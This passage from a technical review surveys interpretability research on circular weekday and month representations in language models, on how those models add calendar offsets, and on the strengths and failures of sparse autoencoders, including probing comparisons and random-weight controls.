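A circle meets neither condition. If a point on a circle of radius 1 has a horizontal coordinate of 1, its vertical coordinate must be 0, so the coordinates are not independent. Rotating the axes does not make them independent, because the circle has the same shape after any rotation. The circle is not a mixture either, because a straight line crosses it at two points at most.

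Real activations never fit these conditions exactly, so the researchers scored how closely each group fits them. One score is the lowest mutual information (a measure of dependence) between the two coordinates across all rotations. The other is the largest share of points that fits inside a narrow straight band. On the two scores combined, GPT-2's groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000.

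These scores describe the shape of the activations, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the definition does not involve interventions.

### Writing a different day onto the circle

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them 49 questions of the form "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar ones about months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the weekday questions and 143 of the month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10 right, about as many as guessing would give, so having the circles is not enough to answer the questions.

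The researchers then changed the activation over the name of the day or month, as follows.

1. Keep the top five principal components of the activations at that token.
2. Fit a linear map from these components to a point on a circle. For the weekdays, numbered d = 0 to 6, the point is (cos(360° × d/7), sin(360° × d/7)).
3. Pick a different day and set the activation so that the map gives that day's point.
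4. Replace everything else in the activation with its average over all the questions, so that no other trace of the original day remains there.
5. Run the rest of the model and compare the logits of the old and new answers.

In the early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the entire activation with one from a question about the new day. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer to the weekday questions was on average 2.58 logits ahead of the old one, or about 13 times as probable. When the researchers used the plane they had found with the SAE, the lead was 2.01 logits. That plane came from general text rather than calendar questions, so the circle is not a by-product of the prompts.

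Since step 4 removes everything else that varied between the questions, the two coordinates must be enough for the later layers to distinguish which day the question names. This is stronger evidence than a plot or a probe could give. However, any code with seven distinguishable values would pass the same test, so passing it doesn't show that the model finds the answer by moving around a circle.

Engels and colleagues also tried points across the whole disc and found that the model's answer depended on the angle. A model that only returned the nearest of the seven days to each point would show the same pattern.

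Information about the day moves to the last token of the question between layers 15 and 17, and the model computes its answer there. The top components at that token showed no circle of answers. At layer 25, the researchers subtracted what the starting day and the number of days each explained separately, and the remainder formed a clear circle ordered by answer. They suggested that the model might use something like the Clock or Pizza algorithm.

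### Six plus August equals 14

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found a different algorithm in Llama-3.1-8B. To find the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February a few layers later. It uses the same neurons to add ordinary numbers.

The model's mistakes were an early hint that it might not compute with the circle. Moving six places round a circle should be equally easy from any month, but the model's accuracy fell as the sum grew. It answered every question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, 68% when it was between 12 and 24, and 31% when it was higher. This evidence is not strong, because the pattern may depend on the model version or the wording. With the prompts that Engels and colleagues used, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 77 of the 78 questions that run past December.

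The main evidence comes from interventions. Feucht and colleagues trained an algorithm to find a set of at most 16 directions that carried one piece of information, such as the starting month. They then ran the model on "six months after October" and copied the activation along those directions into a run on "two months after April". If the directions carry the starting month, the answer should become December, two months after October. They ran this test on the last token of the prompt after every step of every layer.

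| Layer | Token | What Feucht and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout the model | Month in the question | The months lie on a circle |
| 15 | Last token | The number of months to add arrives |
| 18, before the neurons | Last token | The starting month and the number to add can each be swapped separately |
| 18, after the neurons | Last token | Swapping the starting month mostly fails, but the whole answer can be swapped |
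| 22 to 25 | Last token | The answers begin to form a circle |

The neurons in layer 18 therefore combine the two inputs several layers before any calendar circle appears at that token. The pattern was the same for weekdays, hours on a 24-hour clock, and plain sums such as "6+8=".

To find out what layer 18 produces, Feucht and colleagues copied activations between different kinds of question. When they copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied the result of "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model answered 14. Across the month questions, it gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, over 60% of the time.

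A calendar circle could not produce the second experiment's result, because 9 and 21 are the same point, September, on a circle of 12 months. The copied activations made the model answer 9 in one case and 21 in the other, so they still held the full sum. The researchers had also found the directions for each task separately, so the search did not reward turning months into numbers. Even when the model had named the wrong month, the transfer produced the correct sum 63% of the time.

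### Circles that count in tens

The addition in layer 18 involves circles, but not calendar circles. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on ordinary sums to predict the sine and cosine of the sum for different periods. The probes worked well for periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20, and also detected longer periods such as 50 and 100. On the circle with period 10, the sum 14 sits at 144°, as does 4. On the circle with period 2, it sits with the other even numbers. The circles with longer periods separate 14 from 4 and 24.

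All these periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. This may be why the transferred activations sometimes made the model answer 114.

The same probes showed the same circles in the questions about months, weekdays and hours. The researchers also used the probes to steer the model, for example by setting the sum to 6 to make it answer "June". This worked on average, but they had to make the signal ten times stronger than normal, and it largely failed for some prompts, such as "three months after January". The probes may therefore have captured only part of what the model uses.

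Feucht and colleagues next found that 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons, write to the directions carrying the sum. The table shows the model's accuracy when they switched off either these neurons or all the others in the layer. For the calendar and clock questions, the table covers only additions of up to one full cycle.

| Questions | Normal | Only the 28 neurons active in layer 18 | The 28 neurons switched off | Guessing |
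|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Ordinary sums | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

These neurons account for most of the layer's contribution on all four tasks, but the model still performs well above chance without them, so other neurons must also contribute.

The neurons fall into groups, one for each period. Each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its input. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one weighted sum depends mainly on the starting value and the other mainly on the number to add. In one neuron with period 5, for instance, the first is active when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the second is active when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five. Within a group, the neurons' outputs add up to an arrow that points to the position of the starting value plus the number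 to add on that group's circle.

Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. When the researchers switched off only these two, the model gave more probability to the months just before and after the correct one.

The weekdays fit this account less well. When Feucht and colleagues moved results from weekday questions into addition problems, the sums came out 4 too high, as if Monday were day 5. But steering worked best when they counted Saturday as 0. They could not explain this and called it messy, though the neuron experiment shows that the model uses the same neurons for weekdays.

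### How far the two studies conflict

Both sets of results can be right, because the interventions changed different parts of the process. Engels and colleagues changed the activation at the month's name in early layers, whereas the sum forms at a different token in layer 18. The circle could carry the information that the month is August to later layers, which could then convert it to 8. Feucht and colleagues also found the circle at the month's name.

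The circle of answers that Engels and colleagues found at layer 25 also fits this account. In Llama-3.1-8B, such a circle appears only after the model has computed the sum, so the model can't be using it to do the addition.

Feucht and colleagues' results conflict with the suggestion that the model runs a Clock or Pizza algorithm on the calendar circle, and with Engels and colleagues' description of the circles as "the fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks. At least in Llama-3.1-8B, the circle over the month's name is an input to the calculation, but the addition uses a different set of circles.

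That conclusion may not hold for Mistral 7B, which Feucht and colleagues did not analyse. They also did not work out how Llama turns 14 into February, and it could use a calendar circle in that step.

Neither study linked the circle directly to the sum, but an experiment combining the two could. A researcher could move August to September's place on the circle in an early layer, then copy the result from layer 18 into an addition problem. If the model answered 15 instead of 14, it would be getting the number it adds from the circle.

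### Steering along a curve through the days

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked instead whether the shape of Llama-3.1-8B's activations helps to control its answers. The team, which overlaps with that of Feucht and colleagues, worked at the last token in layer 28 of 32, where the model has nearly finished its computation.

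For each day, they averaged the activations for all questions with that answer to get a centroid. They drew a smooth closed curve through the seven centroids and moved the activation along it in 50 steps. On the way from Monday to Thursday, the model's answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. When they moved in a straight line between the same two centroids, the answer jumped between days that are not neighbours. Near the middle of some straight paths, words unrelated to the task had more probability than any single day.

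To measure how natural the answers were, the researchers fitted a second curve to the model's probabilities without intervention and added up how far the steered probabilities were from it. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 when steering followed the first curve and 0.93 when it followed straight lines. For months, the totals were 0.36 and 1.09. Sequences with two ends, such as letters and ages, gave similar ratios.

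The comparison is not entirely fair, because the two methods also replaced different amounts of the activation. Steering along the curve changed only 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation, while steering in a straight line replaced the entire activation with a blend of two averages. Some of the unnatural answers may come from losing the rest of the activation, which a straight line through the same 64 components would have kept.

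The ordered answers could also arise without a circle. Suppose each day had its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, and each day's logit were 10 times the activation along its direction. Halfway along a straight line from Monday to Thursday, both days would have a logit of 5, while Tuesday and Wednesday would have 0, so the answer would jump from Monday to Thursday. A curve through the points for Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday would produce all four answers in order, even though these points do not form a circle.

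The days have no natural order in that example, but they do in Llama's activations. Wurgaft and colleagues took the order from the angle of each day's centroid on the first two principal components. But the jumps show that Llama's activations do not lie on a flat circle. If they did, and the model chose the day with the nearest angle, a straight line from Monday to Thursday would also pass through the angles for Tuesday and Wednesday. The dimensions that a two-dimensional plot leaves out must therefore affect the answer.

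The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse, choosing a gradual sequence of output probabilities and searching for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. This is partly expected, since activations that produce Tuesday's usual probabilities are likely to lie near Tuesday's usual activations. Still, the result shows that the curve follows activations the model can turn into ordinary answers.

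### Seven states instead of a ring

A circle through the seven weekdays also contains the points between them, which may not represent anything in the model. Engels and colleagues had some evidence that they do. On their plot of Mistral's activations, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle tracked time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested this idea in *Spokes, Not a Ring* (October 2026) and concluded that the weekdays behave like seven separate states.

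The first test measured how much the model reacts to small changes at different points on the curve. Earlier studies had found that ordinary activations tend to sit in regions where small changes have little effect on later layers. If the whole curve were meaningful, the model should be about equally sensitive all the way round.

Gupta and colleagues used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They changed the layer 2 activation at the day's name and recorded the effect on layer 28 at the end of the sentence. Sensitivity to these changes had seven minima, one at each day, and the low regions stretched inwards and outwards from each day like the spokes of a wheel.

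The effect depends on the direction of the change. Along the curve, Llama was 3.7 times as sensitive between the days as at them, and Mistral was 6.7 times as sensitive. Averaged over all directions, the difference was only 12% in Llama and 30% in Mistral. GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, was 1.3 times as sensitive between the days along the curve, and showed almost no difference in other directions. The researchers acknowledge that nobody fully understands why these regions of low sensitivity exist, which limits what they can prove.

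### Why the layer matters

When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation round the curve at a constant speed in layer 2, the output changed in steps, staying nearly constant close to each day and changing quickly between days. At layer 28, the change was much smoother. They found the same contrast with the questions Wurgaft and colleagues had used, comparing the day's name at layer 2 with the last token at layer 28.

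An activation changed at layer 2 passes through almost the whole model, and the later layers can push an in-between value towards the nearest day. At layer 28, few layers remain, so a blend of Monday and Tuesday turns fairly directly into a blend of the two answers. Smooth steering late in the model is therefore weak evidence that the earlier layers treat the days as points on a continuous scale.

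Steps alone do not rule out a continuous scale either, because a model could track the exact time and round it to the nearest day in sentences where only the day matters. Gupta and colleagues therefore looked for inputs that might fill the gaps between days.

### Looking for something between the days

Gupta and colleagues combined 22 clock times with the seven days in sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." The first principal component tracked the time, and the second and third contained the circle of days. The main axis for time was almost perpendicular to the plane of the circle, at an angle of 88°.

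A small part of the variation did lie in the plane. As Engels and colleagues had reported, early times were shifted towards the day before and late times towards the day after. But the shifts were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size.

The earlier plot could not have shown this, because Engels and colleagues had projected the activations onto the two main components of the day names alone. The time axis is at an angle of 88° to that plane, so a movement along it would appear in the plot at only about 3.5% of its true length.

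Gupta and colleagues also checked whether the model uses the shift. They gave it sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the hour it predicted. Moving the activation halfway to the next day along the curve changed the prediction by about a minute at most. Moving it the same distance off the curve, along the direction that separates late from early, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

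Sentences that left the day uncertain did not fill the gaps between days either. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations stayed near one day's spoke and moved towards the centre as the two days became equally likely. For days two or three apart, the activations formed two clusters. An average over these sentences could land between the clusters, where there were few individual activations.

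Lastly, the researchers collected 49,678 short passages from the web that ended in the name of a day. When plotted, the activations were so scattered that they seemed to fill the gaps between days. To find out why, the researchers replaced the final day in each passage with each of the other six, then subtracted the average activation of the seven versions from each one. The scatter around each day fell from 0.65 to 0.23 times the radius of the circle, leaving seven distinct clusters. The preceding text had mostly shifted all seven days together, without rotating the circle.

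The gaps are therefore empty only after this correction. Later layers receive the uncorrected activations, so they must either adjust for the shift or use directions it does not affect. Gupta and colleagues did not test which happens.

### What each side can still claim

The evidence that the weekday circle measures time continuously is now weak, but in some models the gaps between days may contain something. In Mistral, Engels and colleagues found "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. Gupta and colleagues would not have seen this, because all the weekday passages they analysed ended in the name of a day. These words would add a few separate points without making the circle continuous, but they suggest that a position between two days can have a meaning.

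Wurgaft and colleagues can still claim that steering along their curve moves a model's answers through the days in order better than steering along a straight line. This result does not require every point on the curve to represent something. It also does not depend on how the model adds, because the sum is already present ten layers before the layer they steered.

Gupta and colleagues argue that the weekdays form separate states in Llama, but they acknowledge that separate states are especially likely for weekdays because there are only seven. Continuous quantities may behave differently. Wurgaft and colleagues studied one, the position of a car, in a small network that predicts the next frame of a simulation in which the car climbs out of a valley. When they moved the activations along a curve through those for the car's successive positions, the car moved smoothly up the hill in the predicted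 frames. When they moved the activations along a straight line instead, the car blurred and then jumped to its destination.

That network would be a good control for the sensitivity test. If the test also found separate low-sensitivity regions along the curve for the car's position, low sensitivity at the seven weekdays would be much weaker evidence that the days are separate states.

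## Sparse autoencoders applied to curved concepts in Llama

Most of the studies of weekdays and months started from prompts about them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require such prompts, because researchers train it on activations from ordinary text. Engels and colleagues found their circles using SAEs, but only in groups of latents, since no single latent can cover a circle. A single latent also can't cover the curves for ages, colours or dates in Llama-3.1-8B.

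### Rebuilding an activation vector from a few latents

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of latent activations:

z = ReLU(Wx + b).

The decoder multiplies each latent's direction dⱼ by its activation zⱼ and adds up the results to rebuild the vector:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c.

Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to minimise the average of

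‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ).

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most latents to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Each direction has length 1, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller. TopK, a common variant, drops the penalty and keeps only the k most active latents. Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and an SAE for it might have 32,768 latents, with 64 active on each token.

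The sparsity penalty can separate features that PCA mixes, such as the two properties in the earlier two-unit layer, with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). If an input has only the first property, at strength 1, a dictionary of the true directions rebuilds it with one latent, at an activation of 1. A dictionary of the principal components, (2, 1)/√5 and (1, −2)/√5, uses two latents, at 0.89 and 0.45, for a total of 1.34. The true directions therefore have the lower penalty if the properties seldom occur together. If they always occur together at strength 1, the input is (1.6, 0.8), and the penalty is 2 with the true directions but only 1.79 with the first component.

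### How a latent gets its label

An SAE has too many latents to name by hand, so researchers usually ask a language model to name them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a standard procedure for this in 2025.

1. Record how active the latent is on each token of a large collection of text.
2. Show the language model passages with the highest activations, passages with lower ones and passages where the latent is inactive. Ask it to describe what activates the latent.
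3. Give it new passages and ask it to estimate the latent's activation on each, using only the description.
4. Score the label by the rank correlation between the estimates and the true activations.

The average score over all latents can mislead, because a latent that is almost never active counts as much as one that is always active. Smith and colleagues imagine an SAE in which most latents each detect one particular pair of words, while a few uninterpretable ones do nearly all the reconstruction. Its average score would be excellent. They recommend weighting each latent's score by how often the latent is active.

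Researchers can also test a label by steering the model along the latent's direction and checking whether the output changes as expected. In 2024, Anthropic did this with a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began to mention the bridge in answers to unrelated questions.

Training an SAE is a more direct way to find features than using a projection, and it avoids PCA's limits on the number of directions and the angles between them. For any new text, a researcher can look up which latents are active, then increase or remove one and observe the output. This provisionally answers each part of a feature-level explanation, although the SAE is trained on one layer in isolation and may find features of the activations rather than features of the model.

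### Capture, tiling and dilution

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) compared PCA plots of Llama-3.1-8B's activations with how SAEs represent the same activations. They wrote prompts that varied in one concept, such as "They are 40 years old." or "Today it's 72 degrees Fahrenheit outside", and recorded the last token's activation at layer 19 of 32. When projected onto the leading principal components, ages and temperatures formed lines, days formed a circle, and years formed a helix. About 900 colours formed a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around it.

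Bhalla and colleagues also steered the model between the average activations for neighbouring values, using enough components to keep 90% of the variance. As they steered across temperatures, the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly" and "hot" changed smoothly. Some of the variation in the plotted shapes therefore affects the output, but, as with the weekdays, smooth steering at a late layer is weak evidence about earlier layers.

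An SAE can represent such a shape in several ways. Suppose the seven weekdays lie evenly on a flat circle of radius 1.

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of latents spans the whole shape. Two latents pointing along (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild the day at angle θ with activations 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ, if the decoder's constant is (−1, −1). The constant is necessary because latent activations can't be negative.
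- **Tiling:** each latent covers one patch. Seven latents point at the seven days, and only Monday's latent is active on Monday.
- **Dilution:** many latents with overlapping patches are active for each day, and no small group covers the whole circle.

The sparsity penalty favours tiling here, because the total activation averaged over the seven days is 1 with tiling and 2 with capture. Capture also raises the penalty on text that mentions no day, because both latents must stay at 1 to cancel the constant. Tiling uses seven latents instead of two, but an SAE with 32,768 latents may have enough to spare.

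### When capture is possible

Bhalla and colleagues proved that capture occurs under four conditions.

1. The shape lies in a flat space with k dimensions, such as two for a circle or three for a helix.
2. The dictionary contains k latents whose directions span exactly that space.
3. No two latents in the dictionary point in similar directions. The cosine between any two must be below 1/(2k − 1).
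4. The SAE rebuilds the shape with little error.

Those k latents can then rebuild the shape on their own, with an error that is small if the SAE's error is small.

For a circle, the third condition requires every cosine between latents to be below 1/3. If seven latents are spaced evenly round a circle, neighbouring latents have a cosine of 0.62, so the theorem excludes tiling by assumption. The theorem also assumes that the dictionary already contains the right latents, and does not show that training will put them there. The proof replaces the trained encoder with an idealised procedure for choosing the activations that can produce negative values.

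To see what training produces, Bhalla and colleagues built a benchmark of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, placed at random in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four shapes. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million such points, allowing between 3 and 25 latents to be active at once.

The sparse autoencoders captured the shapes best with about four active latents. With very few, unrelated shapes shared the same latents, and with many, each shape was spread over redundant ones. Four is surprisingly low, because each shape needs about 2.6 latents on average, so capturing four shapes at once should take about ten. The groups of latents were clearest with 8 to 16 active, which is a more plausible number.

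### Diluted shapes in Llama

For Llama, Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on 500 million tokens of general text. They then rebuilt each shape by adding one latent at a time, always choosing the one that accounted for the most remaining variance. The reconstruction kept improving well beyond the number of latents that capture would require, which meant the SAEs had diluted the shapes.

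In most of the SAEs, some latents for years responded to the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Labels such as "years ending in 7" would be accurate, but no single label would reveal the helix, which is obvious in a plot of three principal components. The projection gives the better overview here and the latents show more of the detail, but the projection has an advantage because the prompts varied in little except the year.

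Bhalla and colleagues also compared SAEs with different designs. The latents' directions matched poorly from one SAE to another, but their activations along a given shape matched well. The shape is therefore a more stable finding than any latent that covers part of it.

*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) looked for tiling in two Gemma 2 models. In the smaller model, up to 15 of the 20 latents most relevant to bracket nesting depth were selective, with a peak more than three times their average. One was active only outside all brackets, and others peaked at particular depths. The tiling may be coarser than this suggests, because the average activations for depths 2 to 10 pointed in almost the same direction.

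Up to 12 of the top 20 latents were selective for the size of numbers, measured in powers of ten, but none rose or fell steadily with size, and their activations followed no clear order. A linear probe still partly recovered the size from the same model, with an R² of 0.54 on new text. A researcher who looked only for an orderly family of latents would have missed this information.

### Grouping latents by when they are active

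If an SAE spreads a concept over many latents, researchers need a way to find which latents belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by the cosine similarity of their directions. This can't work for capture, where the latents may be perpendicular, and it may fail for tiling, where they need not point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues therefore grouped latents by when they are active.

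Let sᵢ be 1 if latent i is active on a token and −1 if it is not. The researchers fitted an Ising model, which physicists first used to describe magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

where the first sum runs over all pairs of latents. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. Jᵢⱼ is positive if two latents tend to be active together once the model has taken all the others into account, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Capture should give positive values, clean tiling negative ones and dilution a mixture. The grouping uses the size of Jᵢⱼ and ignores its sign, so latents for Monday and Tuesday can end up in one group precisely because they are almost never active together.

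In a test with three latents each for colours, days and temperature, this method recovered the three groups, while cosine similarity did not. A much simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active when another is, worked about as well. The test used only nine latents, but it suggests that Engels and colleagues may have missed some shapes by grouping latents by cosine similarity.

The method found groups of latents for temperature, colour and political bias when applied to a whole SAE. It also found a group nobody had looked for, which tracks measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues call the approach a workaround, because latents that respond to several concepts make the groups less distinct.

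### Why curvature limits reconstruction

Tiling a curve with straight directions also leaves an error. Suppose m latents point to evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, and only one can be active at a time. Halfway between two of them, the error is sin(180°/m), which is 0.43 for 7 latents and 0.22 for 14, so doubling the number of latents roughly halves the error. Halving the error takes about four times as many latents on a surface, and about a thousand times as many on a ten-dimensional shape.

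*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) looked for these effects in 844 SAEs that Google published for all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. It measured how quickly each layer's reconstruction error fell as the dictionary grew. In the larger model, curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation in this rate between layers. But layers with high curvature also tend to have many dimensions, so measurements on real models can't separate the two influences.

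Zaher and colleagues trained SAEs on 150 artificial shapes, varying curvature and dimension independently to separate their effects. Dimension mostly determined how quickly the error fell, and among shapes with at least seven dimensions it alone accounted for 82% of the variation. Curvature better predicted the error that remained with the largest dictionary, accounting for 51% of the variation compared with 23% for dimension. The SAEs rebuilt flat shapes almost perfectly.

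Zaher and colleagues do not claim that the remaining error would persist in an unlimited dictionary, and in the circle example it would shrink to zero. In practice, though, each further reduction in error takes many more latents, which divide the concept into ever smaller pieces.

### Accurate dictionaries that the model does not use

Even an SAE that reconstructs activations perfectly might not divide a concept as the model does. Chughtai and Bushnaq give the example of activations that lie on a curve in ten dimensions. An SAE could cover the curve with 500 latents, each for a tiny segment, while the model's later layers read it through 100 directions. Those directions might divide most of the curve more coarsely than the latents do, but divide a few important parts more finely.

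For instance, a model that mainly has to tell adults from children needs to separate 17 from 18 but could treat 44 and 45 alike. The SAE's training assigns latents according to how common the ages are and how far apart their activations lie, regardless of which ages the model needs to distinguish.

In another example, a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Later layers use colour and shape separately, so the model's features are blue, red, square and circle. An SAE with four latents will instead learn one latent for each combination, because then only one is active at a time rather than two. A higher sparsity penalty favours this solution even more strongly.

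An SAE's sparsity objective sometimes favours separate latents over combined ones. If a scene contained three colours and three shapes in every pairing, the combined dictionary would need nine active latents and the separate one only six. But the model may not use the sparser dictionary, and the activations alone can't show which one it uses. One reader of Chughtai and Bushnaq's post replied that the combined latents are still informative, since adding up the effects of "red square" and "red circle" gives the effect of red.

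### Features with known directions

SAEs can fail even when every feature is a straight line. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and the right sparsity, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

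When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The three other leading designs accounted for about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one found only 3 of the 3,200. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the SAEs accounted for about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other designs 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well while finding few of the true directions.

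We have no list of a real model's features to check SAEs against, so Korznikov and colleagues made baseline SAEs that could not learn properly. In some, they fixed the latents' directions at random values or kept each direction's cosine with its starting direction above 0.8. In others, they fixed the encoder's weights, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each latent. The table compares these baselines with fully trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B.

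| Measure | Partly random SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance rebuilt | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of automatic labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The limited movement allowed is too small to bring a randomly initialized latent to the cosine of 0.8 that counted as recovery in the artificial data. With 73,728 uniformly random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions, the closest latent to any given feature has a cosine of only about 0.09 with it. Moving that latent as far toward the feature as the rule allows would raise the cosine to about 0.67. These SAEs could therefore score well without matching the model's features closely.

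### Latents in networks with random weights

Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. They asked a language model to label 100 latents from each SAE, then to judge from each label whether the right tokens were marked in a passage. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the labels were about as accurate for the random copies as for the trained models. In a further control, they gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and accuracy fell close to chance.

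The labels for the random copies are accurate. Random layers preserve much of the difference between words, just as untrained layers kept handwritten digits apart in the maps by Rauber and colleagues, so a latent can be active on only one word and get an accurate label even if the network has learned nothing.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores didn't reflect. In later layers, latents in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract features, while latents in the random copies mostly responded to only one or a few. They claim only that an average label score can't show whether SAEs find something extra in trained models.

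### SAEs against simple probes

Another way to evaluate SAEs is to test whether using them improves performance on a practical task. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) chose probing as the task and used 113 datasets, with labels such as whether a headline had run on the front page. For each dataset, they picked the latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on up to 128 of them. They compared these probes, mainly on Gemma 2 9B, with five standard methods that used the original activations.

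To avoid favouring SAEs with hindsight, the researchers chose the best method for each dataset on validation data and then tested it on new examples. They chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes among the candidates slightly lowered the average result. SAE probes also did not help on average when training data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. On eight datasets where the test inputs differed in kind from the training inputs, for example in language, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

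Smith and colleagues obtained similar results when they tried to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They tested their probes on kinds of jailbreaks (prompts worded to get round a model's safety training) that were absent from the probes' training data. A linear probe on the original activations scored an AUROC of 0.999. No single latent could fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fitted it well but did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks.

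The reconstruction itself had lost relevant information. A linear probe trained on the rebuilt activations scored 0.048 lower on the new jailbreaks than one trained on the original activations, but only 0.002 lower on familiar kinds of request. Training the SAE further on conversations reduced the 0.048 gap to 0.039.

SAEs did help Smith and colleagues find a fault in their data. Only the harmless set contained questions, so one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests was one that responded to question marks. They corrected this before training the probes, so the linear probe also benefited from the SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults without SAEs, by reading the texts that scored highest on an ordinary probe. After these and other negative results, the Google DeepMind team gave SAE research lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool.

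### The defence of SAEs

Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, objected that these probing experiments test the wrong claim. Even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not produce better classifiers, because a probe restricted to a few concepts need not generalise better than one without that restriction. Marks saw more promise in tasks that lack suitable training data. For example, if a classifier guesses people's professions partly from their gender, a researcher could find the latents for gender and remove them without any examples labelled by gender.

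That example has since become less impressive, because deleting gendered words also works well. Marks accepted that this weakened the evidence but not the argument. In the same exchange, one of the Google DeepMind researchers compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which help generate hypotheses but do not reveal a model's true directions, and Marks largely agreed. Kantamneni and Engels, in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* (2025), also left open the possibility that a future kind of SAE would be more useful.

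Bhalla and colleagues defend SAEs differently, arguing that curved concepts explain many of the failures. Different SAEs can tile one curve in different ways, so their latents will not match. Steering with one latent pushes the activations off the curve, and a label for one latent describes only a patch of it. They also point to practical successes, including a system that detects personal information for Rakuten and a search for signs of Alzheimer's disease. Both came from Goodfire, where many of these researchers work.

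This defence fits the unstable latents better than it fits the other results. Korznikov and colleagues used straight artificial features, and three of the four designs still missed most of them. A probe with 128 latents could have combined all the patches of a tiled concept, but such probes did not beat simpler methods on average. Tiwari and colleagues found better evidence for single latents. In their experiment, removing certain latents changed the model's outputs far more often than removing random ones.

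The random-weight controls could also test whether groups of latents are more meaningful than single ones. A researcher could apply the co-activation method to one of Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs and to an SAE trained on a copy of Llama with random weights. If the groups for temperature and colour appeared there too, they would reflect patterns in the text more than anything Llama had learned.

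## Line-length counting in Claude 3.5 Haiku described four ways

Bhalla and colleagues chose concepts such as ages and years before they trained any SAEs, so they knew what to plot. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) set out to explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic, decides when to start a new line. They did not know beforehand what the model would represent, so they needed latents to find out.

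Many documents, such as source code, old emails and court rulings, keep every line within a fixed width. To predict the next token in such a document, a model has to work out whether the next word still fits. One test prompt had lines of at most 50 characters and ended with "element with atomic number 13, also called". That line has 42 characters, and "aluminum" with the space before it would bring the total to 51, so the model should predict a newline, the token that ends a line. If the element were number 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit because it brings the total to only 46.

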